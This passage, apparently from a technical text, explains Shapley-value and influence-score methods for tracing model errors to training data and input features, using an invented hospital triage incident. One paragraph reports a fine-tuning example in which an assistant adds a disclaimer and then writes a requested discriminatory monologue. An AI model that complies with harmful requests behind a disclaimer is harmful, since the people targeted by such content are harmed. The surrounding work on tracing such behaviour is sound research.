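Another of their experiments is closer to an incident investigation. The players were 22 British health centres whose patients' records trained a model to predict colon cancer. One centre, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham, patients who developed the cancer were not significantly older than the others. If they are right, the centre's records hurt the model without containing any mistakes, and investigators would be wrong to blame the centre for bad records.

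The centres' values also depended on the learning algorithm. Ghorbani and Zou calculated them for ten cancers with three kinds of model. The rank correlation between the values from logistic regression and those from a random forest averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.18 to 0.80. For logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour model, it averaged 0.32. An investigator who retrains with a model that takes less compute than the deployed one may therefore rank the suspected centres differently.

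### Shares without retraining

A nearest-neighbour model, such as the one in Shen and colleagues' experiment, has no training phase. If one of the most similar records is missing, the next most similar takes its place. In 2019, Ruoxi Jia and colleagues used this property to calculate Shapley shares without retraining, as Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2024) recount in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines*.

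The calculation is shortest when the model uses only the single most similar record. Take one patient whom the model missed, and rank the n training records by similarity, with record 1 the closest. Let eᵢ be 1 if the label of record i would lead to a miss and 0 if it would not. The least similar record decides the classification only when it joins first, which happens in one order out of n, so its share is eₙ/n. The other shares follow one by one, moving up the ranking:

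$$\phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{e_i-e_{i+1}}{i}$$

Swapping record i for record i + 1 makes a difference only when no closer record is present. This happens less often as the number of closer records grows, which is why the formula divides by i.

Suppose that, of three records, the closest and farthest are wrong and the middle one is right. The farthest gets 1/3, the middle one 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the closest −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. These shares add up to the one miss. The middle record's share is negative because in one order (farthest, middle, closest) it corrects the miss caused by the farthest record. The farthest record gets a third of the blame, even though the model never used it for this patient, because it would have decided the case if it had been the only record. Since Shapley values are additive, the investigator can repeat this calculation for every missed patient and add up the results.

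The shares satisfy all four axioms exactly, but they describe the nearest-neighbour model, which is only a stand-in if the hospital deployed a neural network. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that it is unclear how closely such stand-ins approximate the original algorithm and what their shares then mean.

Models also rarely train on records exactly as suppliers delivered them. Preprocessing code joins tables, makes altered copies and rescales columns. An investigator wants shares for the delivered records, because the faults came in with them. Karlaš and colleagues attach a formula to each prepared record that specifies which delivered records it needs. If the code makes several altered copies of a record, each copy needs only that record. If it joins a patient's record to a row about the clinic, the result needs both. In the triage incident,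 an extra copy of a record from A made because of the resampling list would need both A and C. With these formulas, an investigator can work out which prepared records remain in any coalition without running the preprocessing again.

Some preparation steps, such as rescaling a column by its average, use the whole dataset, so every prepared record depends on every delivered one. Karlaš and colleagues handle this by using the full-data average in every coalition. That changes the game slightly, because a source that distorted the average would get no blame for the resulting harm. The vast majority of 500,000 real pipelines from Microsoft fitted the scheme, either directly or with this approximation. The formulas also save time when the model still has to be retrained. In one test with 100 sampled joining orders, they cut the computing time from 666 to 49 seconds for logistic regression and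 from 611 to 291 seconds for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The shares remained about as good at finding wrong labels.

Many other models use only part of the training data for any one prediction. A decision tree, for example, classifies a patient by the training records that ended up in the same leaf. In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the records that can affect a prediction its support set, R, and replace the game v(S) with v(S ∩ R). Every record outside R becomes a null player, so models need to be trained only on coalitions within R. They also train on each distinct coalition only once and reuse the resulting model for every test case it is relevant to. They prove that no correct method can train fewer models.

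The shares stay the same if the records outside R have no effect, as in a nearest-neighbour model that ignores everything beyond a fixed distance. Otherwise, outside records can change the marginal contributions of a record inside R. Yang and colleagues show that the error in that record's share is at most half the total of these changes. The bound is half the total because an outside record can affect another record's marginal contribution only if it joins first, which happens in half of all joining orders.

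Yang and colleagues state that efficiency holds for the reduced game, but the shares may fall short of the original total by whatever the records left out of it contributed. Symmetry also holds only within the reduced game. If the cut-off kept a mislabelled record from A and dropped its copy in B, the two would get different shares even though they are interchangeable. The method also depends on finding a small support set, which may not exist for a large neural network in which every training example affects the same parameters.

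### A game for one training run

When v(S) is measured by retraining, it is strictly an average over the models that the procedure could produce from S, because training involves chance. An incident, however, involves one model from one run. Suppose the deployed triage model had 97 excess misses, while models retrained in the same way have 90 on average. The shares add up to 90, and the axioms give no way to attribute the other seven. Wang and colleagues make this objection to Data Shapley, which gives the same values for every model produced by the same procedure. An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat may well prefer the average, because the developer will run the procedure again. Explaining what the deployed model did requires a game based on the run that produced it.

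Wang and colleagues construct such a game, which they call In-Run Data Shapley. A neural network learns through a long series of small updates. At update t, the training code takes a batch Bₜ of examples and calculates a gradient g_z for each example z. The gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters w would have to move to increase the loss on that example fastest. (The loss is a smooth measure of error.) The code then moves the parameters a small step the other way, where η is the step size:

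$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in B_t} g_z$$

Let L(w) be the loss on one incident case. The game for update t asks how this loss would have changed if only the examples in S had taken part in the update:

$$v_t(S)=L\Bigl(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S} g_z\Bigr)-L(w_t)$$

A positive value means the loss went up. Examples outside the batch are null players in this game. The game for the whole run is the sum of the games for all updates, so by additivity an example's share for the run is the sum of its shares for the updates. Efficiency also holds, because with all examples present, the changes in loss at each update add up to the difference between the loss at the end of training and the loss at the start.

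A batch of a hundred examples still has 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, so Wang and colleagues approximate the loss near wₜ by a Taylor expansion. The first-order version treats the loss as a flat slope. If g* is the gradient of L, then

$$v_t(S)\approx-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S} g^{*}\cdot g_z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_z(v_t)\approx-\eta_t\, g^{*}\cdot g_z$$

Each example now adds the same amount whichever others are present, so that amount is its share. The share of z is negative if learning from z moves the model in a direction that also helps with the incident case, and positive if it moves the model the other way. This version leaves out all interactions within a batch. It is the same as TracIn-Ideal, a score that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020 without using the Shapley value.

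The second-order version adds the curvature of the loss, which the matrix H of its second derivatives describes. The extra term in vₜ(S) is

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\Bigl(\sum_{z\in S} g_z\Bigr)^{\!\top} H\,\Bigl(\sum_{z\in S} g_z\Bigr)$$

Multiplied out, this contains one term for each example alone and one for each pair. A pair's term appears only when both examples are present, so they split it evenly, and z's share grows by

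$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H\sum_{j\in B_t} g_j$$

The second-order version keeps interactions between two examples in the same batch and drops those among three or more. Wang and colleagues note that if a batch contains many near-copies of an example, the pairwise interaction term spreads the value among them.

Neither version fully captures interactions between examples in different batches. Each update's game starts from the parameters that the real run had reached with all the data, so the sum of the games is not the error of a model trained on S alone. If the run drew a mislabelled record from A early and B's copy of it much later, the model would probably have learned the wrong label before it reached B's copy, and B's copy would get a smaller share, even though A and B are symmetric in the retraining game.

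The shares also divide a different total, the change in loss since the start of training, rather than the 90 misses relative to clean data. An untrained model does badly on nearly everything, so the loss on a missed patient may still have fallen over the run. The comparison makes more sense when the harmful behaviour appeared during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, because the starting point is then the model before fine-tuning. C, the resampling list, would get no share because it has no gradient of its own. Its effect would go to the records that the code drew more often because of it.

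### What In-Run Data Shapley can do

Wang and colleagues tried the method on GPT2-small, an early language model, which they trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. For a single update, the first-order approximation was generally within 10 per cent of the true change in loss, and the second-order one within 4 per cent. Calculating a separate gradient for every example would have made training far slower, so they obtained the products of gradients from calculations that training performs anyway. Computing the first-order shares then added almost nothing to the running time, and computing the second-order shares roughly doubled it.

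One experiment used GPT-4 to rewrite a Wikipedia passage from the training data to varying degrees, then checked how high the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts for each rewrite. The original ranked first for a light paraphrase. For a new story that shared only its topic, it ranked around 142nd by the second-order shares, 292nd by influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing data, and 20,917th by a comparison of the words. The shares can therefore detect a connection that a text search would miss, but the experiment does not establish how much the passage contributed.

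In another experiment, about 16 per cent of the training texts had made the model worse on a set of test texts, according to the second-order shares. Wang and colleagues removed those training texts and trained again, and the new model reached the same loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps. This result is better evidence than a ranking because it confirms that the removed texts, as a group, had slowed training.

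The method calculates the shares during training and needs the test cases from the start. These were available in the experiments, but an incident investigator learns of the incident cases only after deployment. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists the need for test cases from the start among its key limitations. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers save copies of the model at intervals so that investigators can approximate the shares later. But they warn, in discussing an earlier method of this kind, that the results depend heavily on the choice of copies.

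The fast calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers often train with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each step using earlier gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this problem. Wang and colleagues use plain gradient descent as a proxy for Adam and report that this works in practice, but the shares then add up to the change in loss under the proxy's updates. An investigator who relies on efficiency should compare their sum with the actual change in loss.

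### Influence scores for language models

Someone investigating a large language model may have only the finished model and its fine-tuning data. Recent attempts to trace unsafe behaviour to training examples under these conditions use influence scores. The classic version, the influence function, is

$$I(z,q)=g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

where g_z and g_q are the gradients for a training example z and a query q in the finished model, and H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score estimates how much worse the model would do on q if the developer had trained it without z. It is therefore an approximation to a removal effect. Identical examples get identical scores, and the scores for several queries can be added up, but nothing makes the scores of all examples add up to the error. In the triage incident, the exact removal effects are 0 for A, B and D and 30 for C,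 which leaves 60 of the 90 misses unassigned.

| Method | Result | What the values add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on coalitions (Data Shapley) | Shapley shares | Average error of models trained by the same procedure |
| Nearest-neighbour method | Shapley shares | Error of the nearest-neighbour model |
| Local Shapley | Shapley shares | Error of a model trained only on the support set |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Shapley shares, after a Taylor approximation | Approximate change in loss over one training run |
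| Influence functions | Influence scores | No fixed total |

The main practical problem with influence functions is storing a gradient for every training example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients so that the method works on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. On OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, it cuts storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and the time for 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds, with a small loss of quality.

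In a search for training examples that affected the model's behaviour on sensitive subjects, two influence methods independently ranked the same fine-tuning example first for many different queries. In it, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue, presented as fiction set in the distant future. The assistant considers the safety problem, adds a disclaimer and writes the monologue anyway. The queries had little in common with this example on the surface. One was about the psychological effects of verbal abuse, and another was about a negligence case. A search for examples with similar internal representations did not find it.

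Li and colleagues think the model may have learned a general habit of complying with a disclaimer. That is plausible, and an investigator would want to see the example. But the case study does not report retraining the model without it, and Li and colleagues suggest replacing such examples and testing the model again as a next step. The example's top rank also does not measure what fraction of the behaviour came from it. Li and colleagues compared their scores with real removals on a much smaller task, training GPT2-small 2,550 times, with and without each of 50 examples. The average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.40, so the scores are only a rough guide even to removal effects.

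In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trace a model's refusals, instead of its loss, to training examples. They fitted a simple linear formula that predicts from 75 internal features whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, will refuse a request. Then they measured how one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected the wrong features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on all the examples. These measurements are also influence scores, and they describe the formula more directly than the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the formula's predictions were right 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for always predicting the more common outcome.

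An investigator must also choose among many such methods, which often give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve of them on seven language models and five fine-tuning datasets. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or overlapping words. Rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from embedding methods. Even within the gradient family, influence functions and simple products of gradients produced very different overall rankings, although they matched much more often on which of two examples mattered more.

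Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Diehl and Wilson found the same problem with the choice of game, but the influence methods do not even estimate the same quantity. Schoenegger and Roth left out methods that require retraining because these would have taken too much computation, so their comparison does not show which of the twelve comes closest to Shapley shares.

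## Dividing an error among input features

An investigator can also divide an error among the trained model's input features instead of its training data. This takes far less computation than retraining, because evaluating each coalition of features only requires running the deployed model on altered records.

The feature shares describe how the model used its inputs, but they don't identify the training data that led it to use them that way. If the triage model learned from the wrong labels in source A to treat a normal pulse as reassuring, the shares may attribute the error to the pulse, but they cannot trace it to source A.

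### Predictions and errors

The usual tool for dividing an error among input features is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. SHAP normally divides a prediction, so its shares add up to the difference between the model's output for one case and a reference output. An error also depends on the correct answer, so dividing the error instead of the prediction can give very different shares.

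Suppose a model adds its two inputs, f = x₁ + x₂. In the case investigated, both inputs are 2, so the model outputs 4, but the correct answer is 2. The investigator sets an absent input to 0.

| Inputs present | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 |
| x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 4 | 4 |

Dividing the prediction gives each input a share of 2. With the squared error, whichever input joins first removes an error of 4, and the other brings it back. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so both shares are (−4 + 4)/2 = 0. Efficiency still holds, because the total to divide is v(N) − v(∅), and the model is exactly as wrong with both inputs as with neither. But resetting either input to 0 would have corrected the answer, so a share of zero does not clear an input. (The same can happen when dividing predictions, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026)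 show in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.)

The interaction comes from the error measure, not the model, because each input adds 2 to the output regardless of the other. If the correct answer were 0, the errors would be 0, 4, 4 and 16. Each input's share of the error would then be 8, while its share of the prediction would still be 2.

Dividing the error can expose faults that other checks miss. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on one year of records to predict how long hospital procedures take, then simulated its deployment over the next three years. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but room 6's share of the error changed sharply when it began. The method also revealed a real fault that had gone unnoticed, a temporary configuration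 problem in the electronic records. It appeared as a spike in general anaesthesia's share of the error.

A third feature, a heart-rhythm disorder, at first lowered the error and later raised it. The records were correct, but new technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for that disorder took. When a feature's share of the error rises, the investigator therefore has to find out whether its values are wrong or conditions have changed.

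Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, compared prediction shares with error shares. They trained a model to predict deaths from US health survey data, then recorded weight in pounds instead of kilograms in some of the later survey rounds. The prediction shares for weight kept roughly the same shape, so the fault was hard to see. The error shares showed it clearly among people who died, but not among survivors. The model treated higher weight as protective, so the inflated figures moved its predictions for survivors closer to the correct answer.

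When an incident involves many cases, the investigator can again calculate shares for each case and average them. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proves that this gives the same result as dividing the average error directly. But averaging over everyone in the health survey would mix people the wrong units harmed with people they happened to help, so it is usually better to average over the incident's cases and to keep the individual shares.

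### Three ways to make a feature absent

Let x be the record under investigation, y the correct answer and ℓ the error measure. We write x_S for the record's values for the features in S, and S̄ for the absent features. Researchers use three main games, which differ in the values that replace the absent features.

- The baseline game takes the absent values from one fixed reference record x′, so v(S) = ℓ(f(x_S, x′_S̄), y).
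- The interventional game takes them from many reference records in turn and averages the errors, without regard to the values in x_S.
- The conditional game also averages, but only over records that match x on every feature in S.

The choice of baseline can move the entire error from one feature to another. Suppose a model misses severe cases when two flags are both 1, so its error on such a case is x₁x₂ = 1. If the baseline is (0, 0), the error appears only when both flags are present, so each gets 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0), the first flag has the same value whether it is present or absent, so it is a null player and the second flag gets the whole error.

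By additivity, the interventional shares are the average of the baseline shares over the reference records, which makes them less dependent on one arbitrary baseline. They still depend on the reference records used. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the product x₁x₂ to show what happens when software draws each absent feature separately. If half of all patients have (0, 0) and half have (1, 1), the average error is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide for a patient with (1, 1). Drawing the flags separately also produces (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no patient has. The average error then falls to 1/4, the total to divide rises to 3/4, and each flag's share rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

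In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model predicts a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex account for much of the prediction. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer contributes, his age matters less and his physical activity matters much more. Both results are correct, but they explain how his prediction differs from those of different groups. For a missed triage case, the natural reference is probably a group of similar patients whom the model ranked correctly, because the investigator wants to know what set this patient apart.

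### A feature the model ignores

Suppose ambulance staff and receptionists each record whether a patient can walk unaided. The two flags, x₁ and x₂, always match and are 1 for half of all patients. The model uses only the ambulance flag and outputs 1, for "mild", when x₁ = 1. One severe patient has a 1 on both flags, so the model wrongly outputs "mild" and its error is 1. If neither flag were known, the expected error would be 1/2, which leaves an excess error of 1/2 to divide.

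| Flags present | Error in the interventional game | Error in the conditional game |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the row for x₂ alone. The interventional game keeps x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from all patients, so x₂ makes no difference. The conditional game draws only from patients with x₂ = 1, all of whom also have x₁ = 1. In the interventional game, x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional game, whichever flag comes first adds the whole 1/2, so each gets 1/4.

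The example is adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). The model never uses the flag x₂, yet x₂ receives half of the excess error. This does not violate the null-player axiom, which applies only to features that never change v(S) when added to a coalition. In the conditional game, adding x₂ to the empty coalition changes the error, so x₂ is not a null player. In the baseline and interventional games, a feature that the model ignores can never change v(S), so it always gets zero.

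Conditional shares can be nonzero even for features the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the other seven still had nonzero conditional shares. An auditor who relied on those shares could accuse a developer of using a patient's sex when the model didn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline game and prove that it is the only method satisfying a set of axioms about the model itself. These include versions of the usual axioms, and they also require that changing a feature's units makes no difference and that a feature's share does not fall when its value rises, if the model's output never decreases with that feature. The axioms don't determine which baseline to use.

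Interventional Shapley values can give different shares to two features that the model treats identically. Suppose again that f = x₁ + x₂, with independent features that can each be 1 or 2, and consider a case where both are 2. If 90 per cent of patients have x₁ = 2 but only 10 per cent have x₂ = 2, the interventional shares of the prediction are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unusual value does more to explain why the output is above average, and that the features are not symmetric in the game. Their reply seems right for an investigation, where the question is usually what was different about the case.

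The order of averaging and calculating the error can also change the total. The games above average the errors, whereas Covert and colleagues average the model's outputs first and then calculate the error. In the example of the two flags, both methods give an expected error of 1/2 if the error is the plain difference from the correct answer. With squared error, averaging the outputs first gives (1/2)² = 1/4, so the excess to divide becomes 3/4 instead of 1/2. Averaging the errors is easier to interpret for an incident, because each altered record is then a case that the model either misses or catches.

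### The dispute over unrealistic records

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional game with a causal argument. They distinguish a patient's true characteristics from the values entered into the model. Only the entered values cause the output, and one can be changed without changing the others. To measure the effect of setting x₂ to 1, one should therefore leave x₁ at its usual distribution instead of restricting it to patients who also have x₂ = 1. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation is the correct method and warn against altering it to match the conditional averages more closely.

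The objection to interventional shares is that changing one value at a time creates records that could not exist, such as a patient who walks unaided on one form but not on the other. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that training does not determine how a model behaves on such records. They tested this with artificial data in which 20 features normally matched, apart from some noise, and 1 per cent of records were outliers whose first five features disagreed with the rest. A model detected the outliers perfectly. Those five features should have had the largest interventional shares, but they did not for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. Conditional shares made far fewer mistakes.

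Interventional shares can also hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of people, but sex had an interventional share of zero. The conditional shares were similar for both models. Other features presumably gave the network much of the same information as sex. A developer who expected an audit could retrain a model this way deliberately.

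Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, give an example that can be checked by hand. Two features measure the same thing in different units, with x₁ always twice x₂. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ therefore give the same output, 21x₂, for every real record. If both features average zero, the interventional shares for the record (2, 1) are 20 and 1 under the first model and 2 and 19 under the second. Janzing and colleagues would say, correctly, that these are different algorithms, but the difference doesn't affect any patient's output.

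However, conditional shares reflect the data as much as the model. Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on every subset of ten features, 1,024 models in all, and divided the accuracy among the features. The resulting shares matched the conditional shares of a single model trained on all ten. Conditional shares therefore mainly show which features carry information about the answer. An investigator who wants to know what one deployed model did with one wrong value needs a different method.

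Conditional shares are also hard to estimate. If a patient's exact blood pressure, weight and other values each appear in only one record, any single feature identifies the patient. The first feature added then gets the whole difference in every order, so all features end up with equal shares, regardless of how the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. The analyst can smooth the data so that near matches count as matches. This helps, but the shares then depend on the amount of smoothing.

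Which game to use depends on the allegation. If someone claims that a wrong value in one field caused a miss, the interventional or baseline game fits, because the faulty record broke the usual pattern and the investigator wants to know how the model responded. If the claim is that the model treated men and women differently, an interventional share of zero for sex is weak evidence against it. When two features are nearly copies, the investigator can treat them as one player. Both games then give the pair of flags 1/2, so they no longer disagree. Chen and colleagues suggest taking the reference records from similar patients, which reduces the number of impossible combinations.

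The investigator also has to check which game the software uses to compute Shapley values. Covert and colleagues define their method with conditional averages, but their algorithm, like SHAP's, samples absent features without conditioning on the present ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two games generally give the same shares only when features are independent, and ask researchers to report which game they used along with their results.

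### Causes outside the model

Changing a patient's recorded age in the interventional game leaves the recorded blood pressure as it was. In reality, age affects blood pressure, and an investigator may want to count that effect too. do-Shapley values include it. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, define the game as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S=x_S)\bigr]$$

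where Y is the outcome, here the model's error. The do-operator means that someone forces the features in S to take their observed values, and everything that they influence changes accordingly. The calculation requires a causal graph, which shows what influences what, and a model of each of those influences. (The word "interventional" can therefore mislead. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for games that follow the causal structure, not for the simple average described above.)

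In the example with two walking flags, if the receptionist copies the ambulance flag, then x₁ causes x₂, and forcing x₂ to be 1 doesn't change x₁. The do-Shapley shares are 1/2 and 0, as in the interventional game. If the ambulance crew instead copies the flag from reception, forcing x₂ also sets x₁, and each flag gets 1/4, as in the conditional game. The second result makes sense for prevention, because a mistake at reception would then reach the model through the ambulance record. The flags match perfectly in both cases, so investigators can't tell from the records alone which result is right and have to find out how the hospital fills in its forms.

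*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. When the ambulance record copies from reception, all of x₂'s share is indirect. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) shows how much this can matter for an error, using a model that predicts shortness of breath from facts such as smoking, cancer and an X-ray result. When the shares reflect only association, the X-ray accounts for part of the model's error on one patient, but it has no direct effect on that error and gets no share in the causal analysis. Smoking has a larger share in the causal analysis than in the associative one, and its share is largest when only direct effects count.

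Witter and colleagues make the calculation faster by using the graph to identify coalitions with equal values. For example, if x₃ blocks every path from x₁ to the outcome, then forcing both features has the same effect as forcing x₃ alone. With d features, the number of distinct values ranges from about d to 2ᵈ, depending on the graph, and their algorithm finds all of them. They also prove that every coalition's value can be determined from the data if the effect of each single feature can be, which is much quicker to check. These results assume that the graph is right. A hospital and a software supplier who disagree about the graph will also disagree about the shares, but their disagreement will be about facts that someone can investigate.

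### When a healthy sensor gets the blame

Some investigators want to find a faulty input, such as a sensor that an attacker has altered, rather than explain how the model used it. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) examines a proposal to find the altered sensor by dividing an anomaly score among all the sensors. The score for a set of sensors S is v(S) = −ln p(x_S), where p is the probability density of their readings when all sensors are working, so rarer readings have higher scores.

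With two sensors, the share of sensor 1 is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,v(\{1\})+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

The term in brackets equals −ln p(x₁ | x₂), which measures how surprising sensor 1's reading is given sensor 2's. If the sensors normally agree and sensor 2 is far off, an ordinary reading from sensor 1 becomes surprising.

Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors whose readings followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, and attacked only sensor 2. Their test flags a sensor when its share exceeds a threshold. As the false readings grew, the probability that the test wrongly flagged sensor 1 approached one. The formula explains why. Measuring both readings in standard deviations from their averages, and leaving out constants, gives

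$$\phi_1=\frac{x_1^2}{4}+\frac{(x_1-0.8\,x_2)^2}{4(1-0.8^2)}$$

If sensor 1 reads exactly its average and sensor 2 is five standard deviations off, sensor 1 gets a share of about 11.1 and sensor 2 about 23.6. Sensor 1's share grows with the square of the anomaly at sensor 2, so it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. A large share therefore doesn't prove that the sensor itself is faulty. The faulty sensor still has the larger share here, so comparing the two would have identified it.

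A simpler test did better. It uses only v({1}), the score of sensor 1's own reading, which stays the same however large the attack on sensor 2. Blum and colleagues also prove that the two tests are identical when the sensors are independent. The score of a coalition is then the sum of its members' scores, so each sensor's share equals its own score and the other coalitions don't need to be computed.

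The simpler test, which scores features one at a time, can miss unusual combinations of normal values. It would have found nothing in Frye and colleagues' experiment with outliers, where every feature had a normal value by itself. Fifteen features that agreed with one another helped to identify the five that did not. With only two sensors, disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as a maintenance log or a third reading.

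### Equally accurate models with different shares

An investigator who cannot run the deployed model and has to build a substitute may assume that one with the same predictions will have the same feature shares. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested this assumption on 24 datasets, with four models made of decision trees and a logistic regression. The models' average accuracy ranged from 79.2 to 82.7 per cent. The paper compared only cases where all five models predicted the same class, and measured whether their SHAP shares ranked the features in a similar order.

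The rank correlation between two models' feature attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. On COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending, Shapley values attributed a "high risk" classification mainly to prior convictions for one tree model and mainly to age for the logistic regression. On a census dataset, the top three features for predicting income were marital status, relationship and occupation in one model, and education, sex and age in the other. Whether a fairness audit flags sex could therefore depend on which model the auditor has.

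This is partly because the models can represent different things. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP share of the prediction is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, whatever the other features are. A tree model can make the effect of blood pressure depend on age, and its SHAP shares then reflect that dependence. Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not close the gap when the true relationship contains such interactions.

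To rule out chance differences in training, Thackshanaramana also trained models on identical data. The rankings from XGBoost, one of the tree models, and logistic regression still had a correlation below 0.5 in 61.9 per cent of cases. Rankings from XGBoost models with different random seeds matched perfectly, but the models were probably identical because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling. Between pairs of neural networks, the correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4 per cent of cases. Even a substitute model of the same type as the original may therefore have different shares.

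These figures probably overstate how often truly equivalent models get different attributions. The models agreed on the class, but SHAP divides a score, and one model may give that class a probability of 51 per cent while another gives it 99 per cent. Thackshanaramana also used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for the logistic regression, and the two may handle absent features differently. But an outside investigator may see only the classes the deployed model predicts, so the comparison is close to what that investigator would face.

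An investigator who has to use a substitute model should build several of different types and, where possible, match them to the deployed model's scores. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation between the models' shares. A further model agreed with the others 89.2 per cent of the time when the score was above 0.7, but only 34.1 per cent of the time when it was below 0.5. The score has no statistical guarantee, and its thresholds come from the datasets in that study.

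Agreement between substitutes is still weaker evidence than an experiment. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP and several other methods with the measured effects of changing features inside a neural network. Agreement among the methods did not indicate whether they matched those effects. If the deployed model accepts even a few queries, the investigator should use them to change the suspected feature in the incident records and count how many misses disappear. The count measures a removal effect rather than a Shapley share, but it comes from the model that made the errors.

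## Which axioms hold when players interact

All four axioms hold exactly in every game, however strongly the players interact, because Shapley's theorem places no condition on v. This includes games with redundant data sources or complementary input features. The axioms do not guarantee some things people often read into the shares, for example that removing a source would reduce the error by the size of its share. Such readings are safe only when contributions simply add up.

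In the invented incident, the shares are 35 for A, 35 for B, 20 for C and 0 for D. The shares are the same in a simpler game where A always adds 35 misses, B adds 35 and C adds 20, whatever else is present. Rechecking the labels in A would prevent 35 misses in the simpler game but none in the incident, because B contains the same wrong labels. The four shares alone are not enough to tell which game they came from.

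### The joint effects behind the shares

Every game is a sum of terms, one for each set of players. These terms are called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) defines a set's dividend as its value minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. Writing h(T) for the dividend of a set T,

$$h(T)=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T}h(R)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}h(T)$$

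where the sums leave out the empty set. Each game has only one such decomposition, as *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes, so two analysts with the same coalition table will get the same dividends.

In the incident, A alone causes 60 misses and so does B alone, so each has a dividend of 60. Together they also cause 60, which is 60 fewer than the sum, so the pair has a dividend of −60. A and C together cause 90 misses, 30 more than A alone, so that pair has a dividend of 30. The same is true of B and C. These dividends add up to 120, but A, B and C together cause only 90 misses, so the set of all three has a dividend of −30. C alone and every set that includes D have dividends of zero.

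| Set | Dividend | Part given to A | Part given to B | Part given to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | – | – |
| B | 60 | – | 60 | – |
| A, B | −60 | −30 | −30 | – |
| A, C | 30 | 15 | – | 15 |
| B, C | 30 | – | 15 | 15 |
| A, B, C | −30 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
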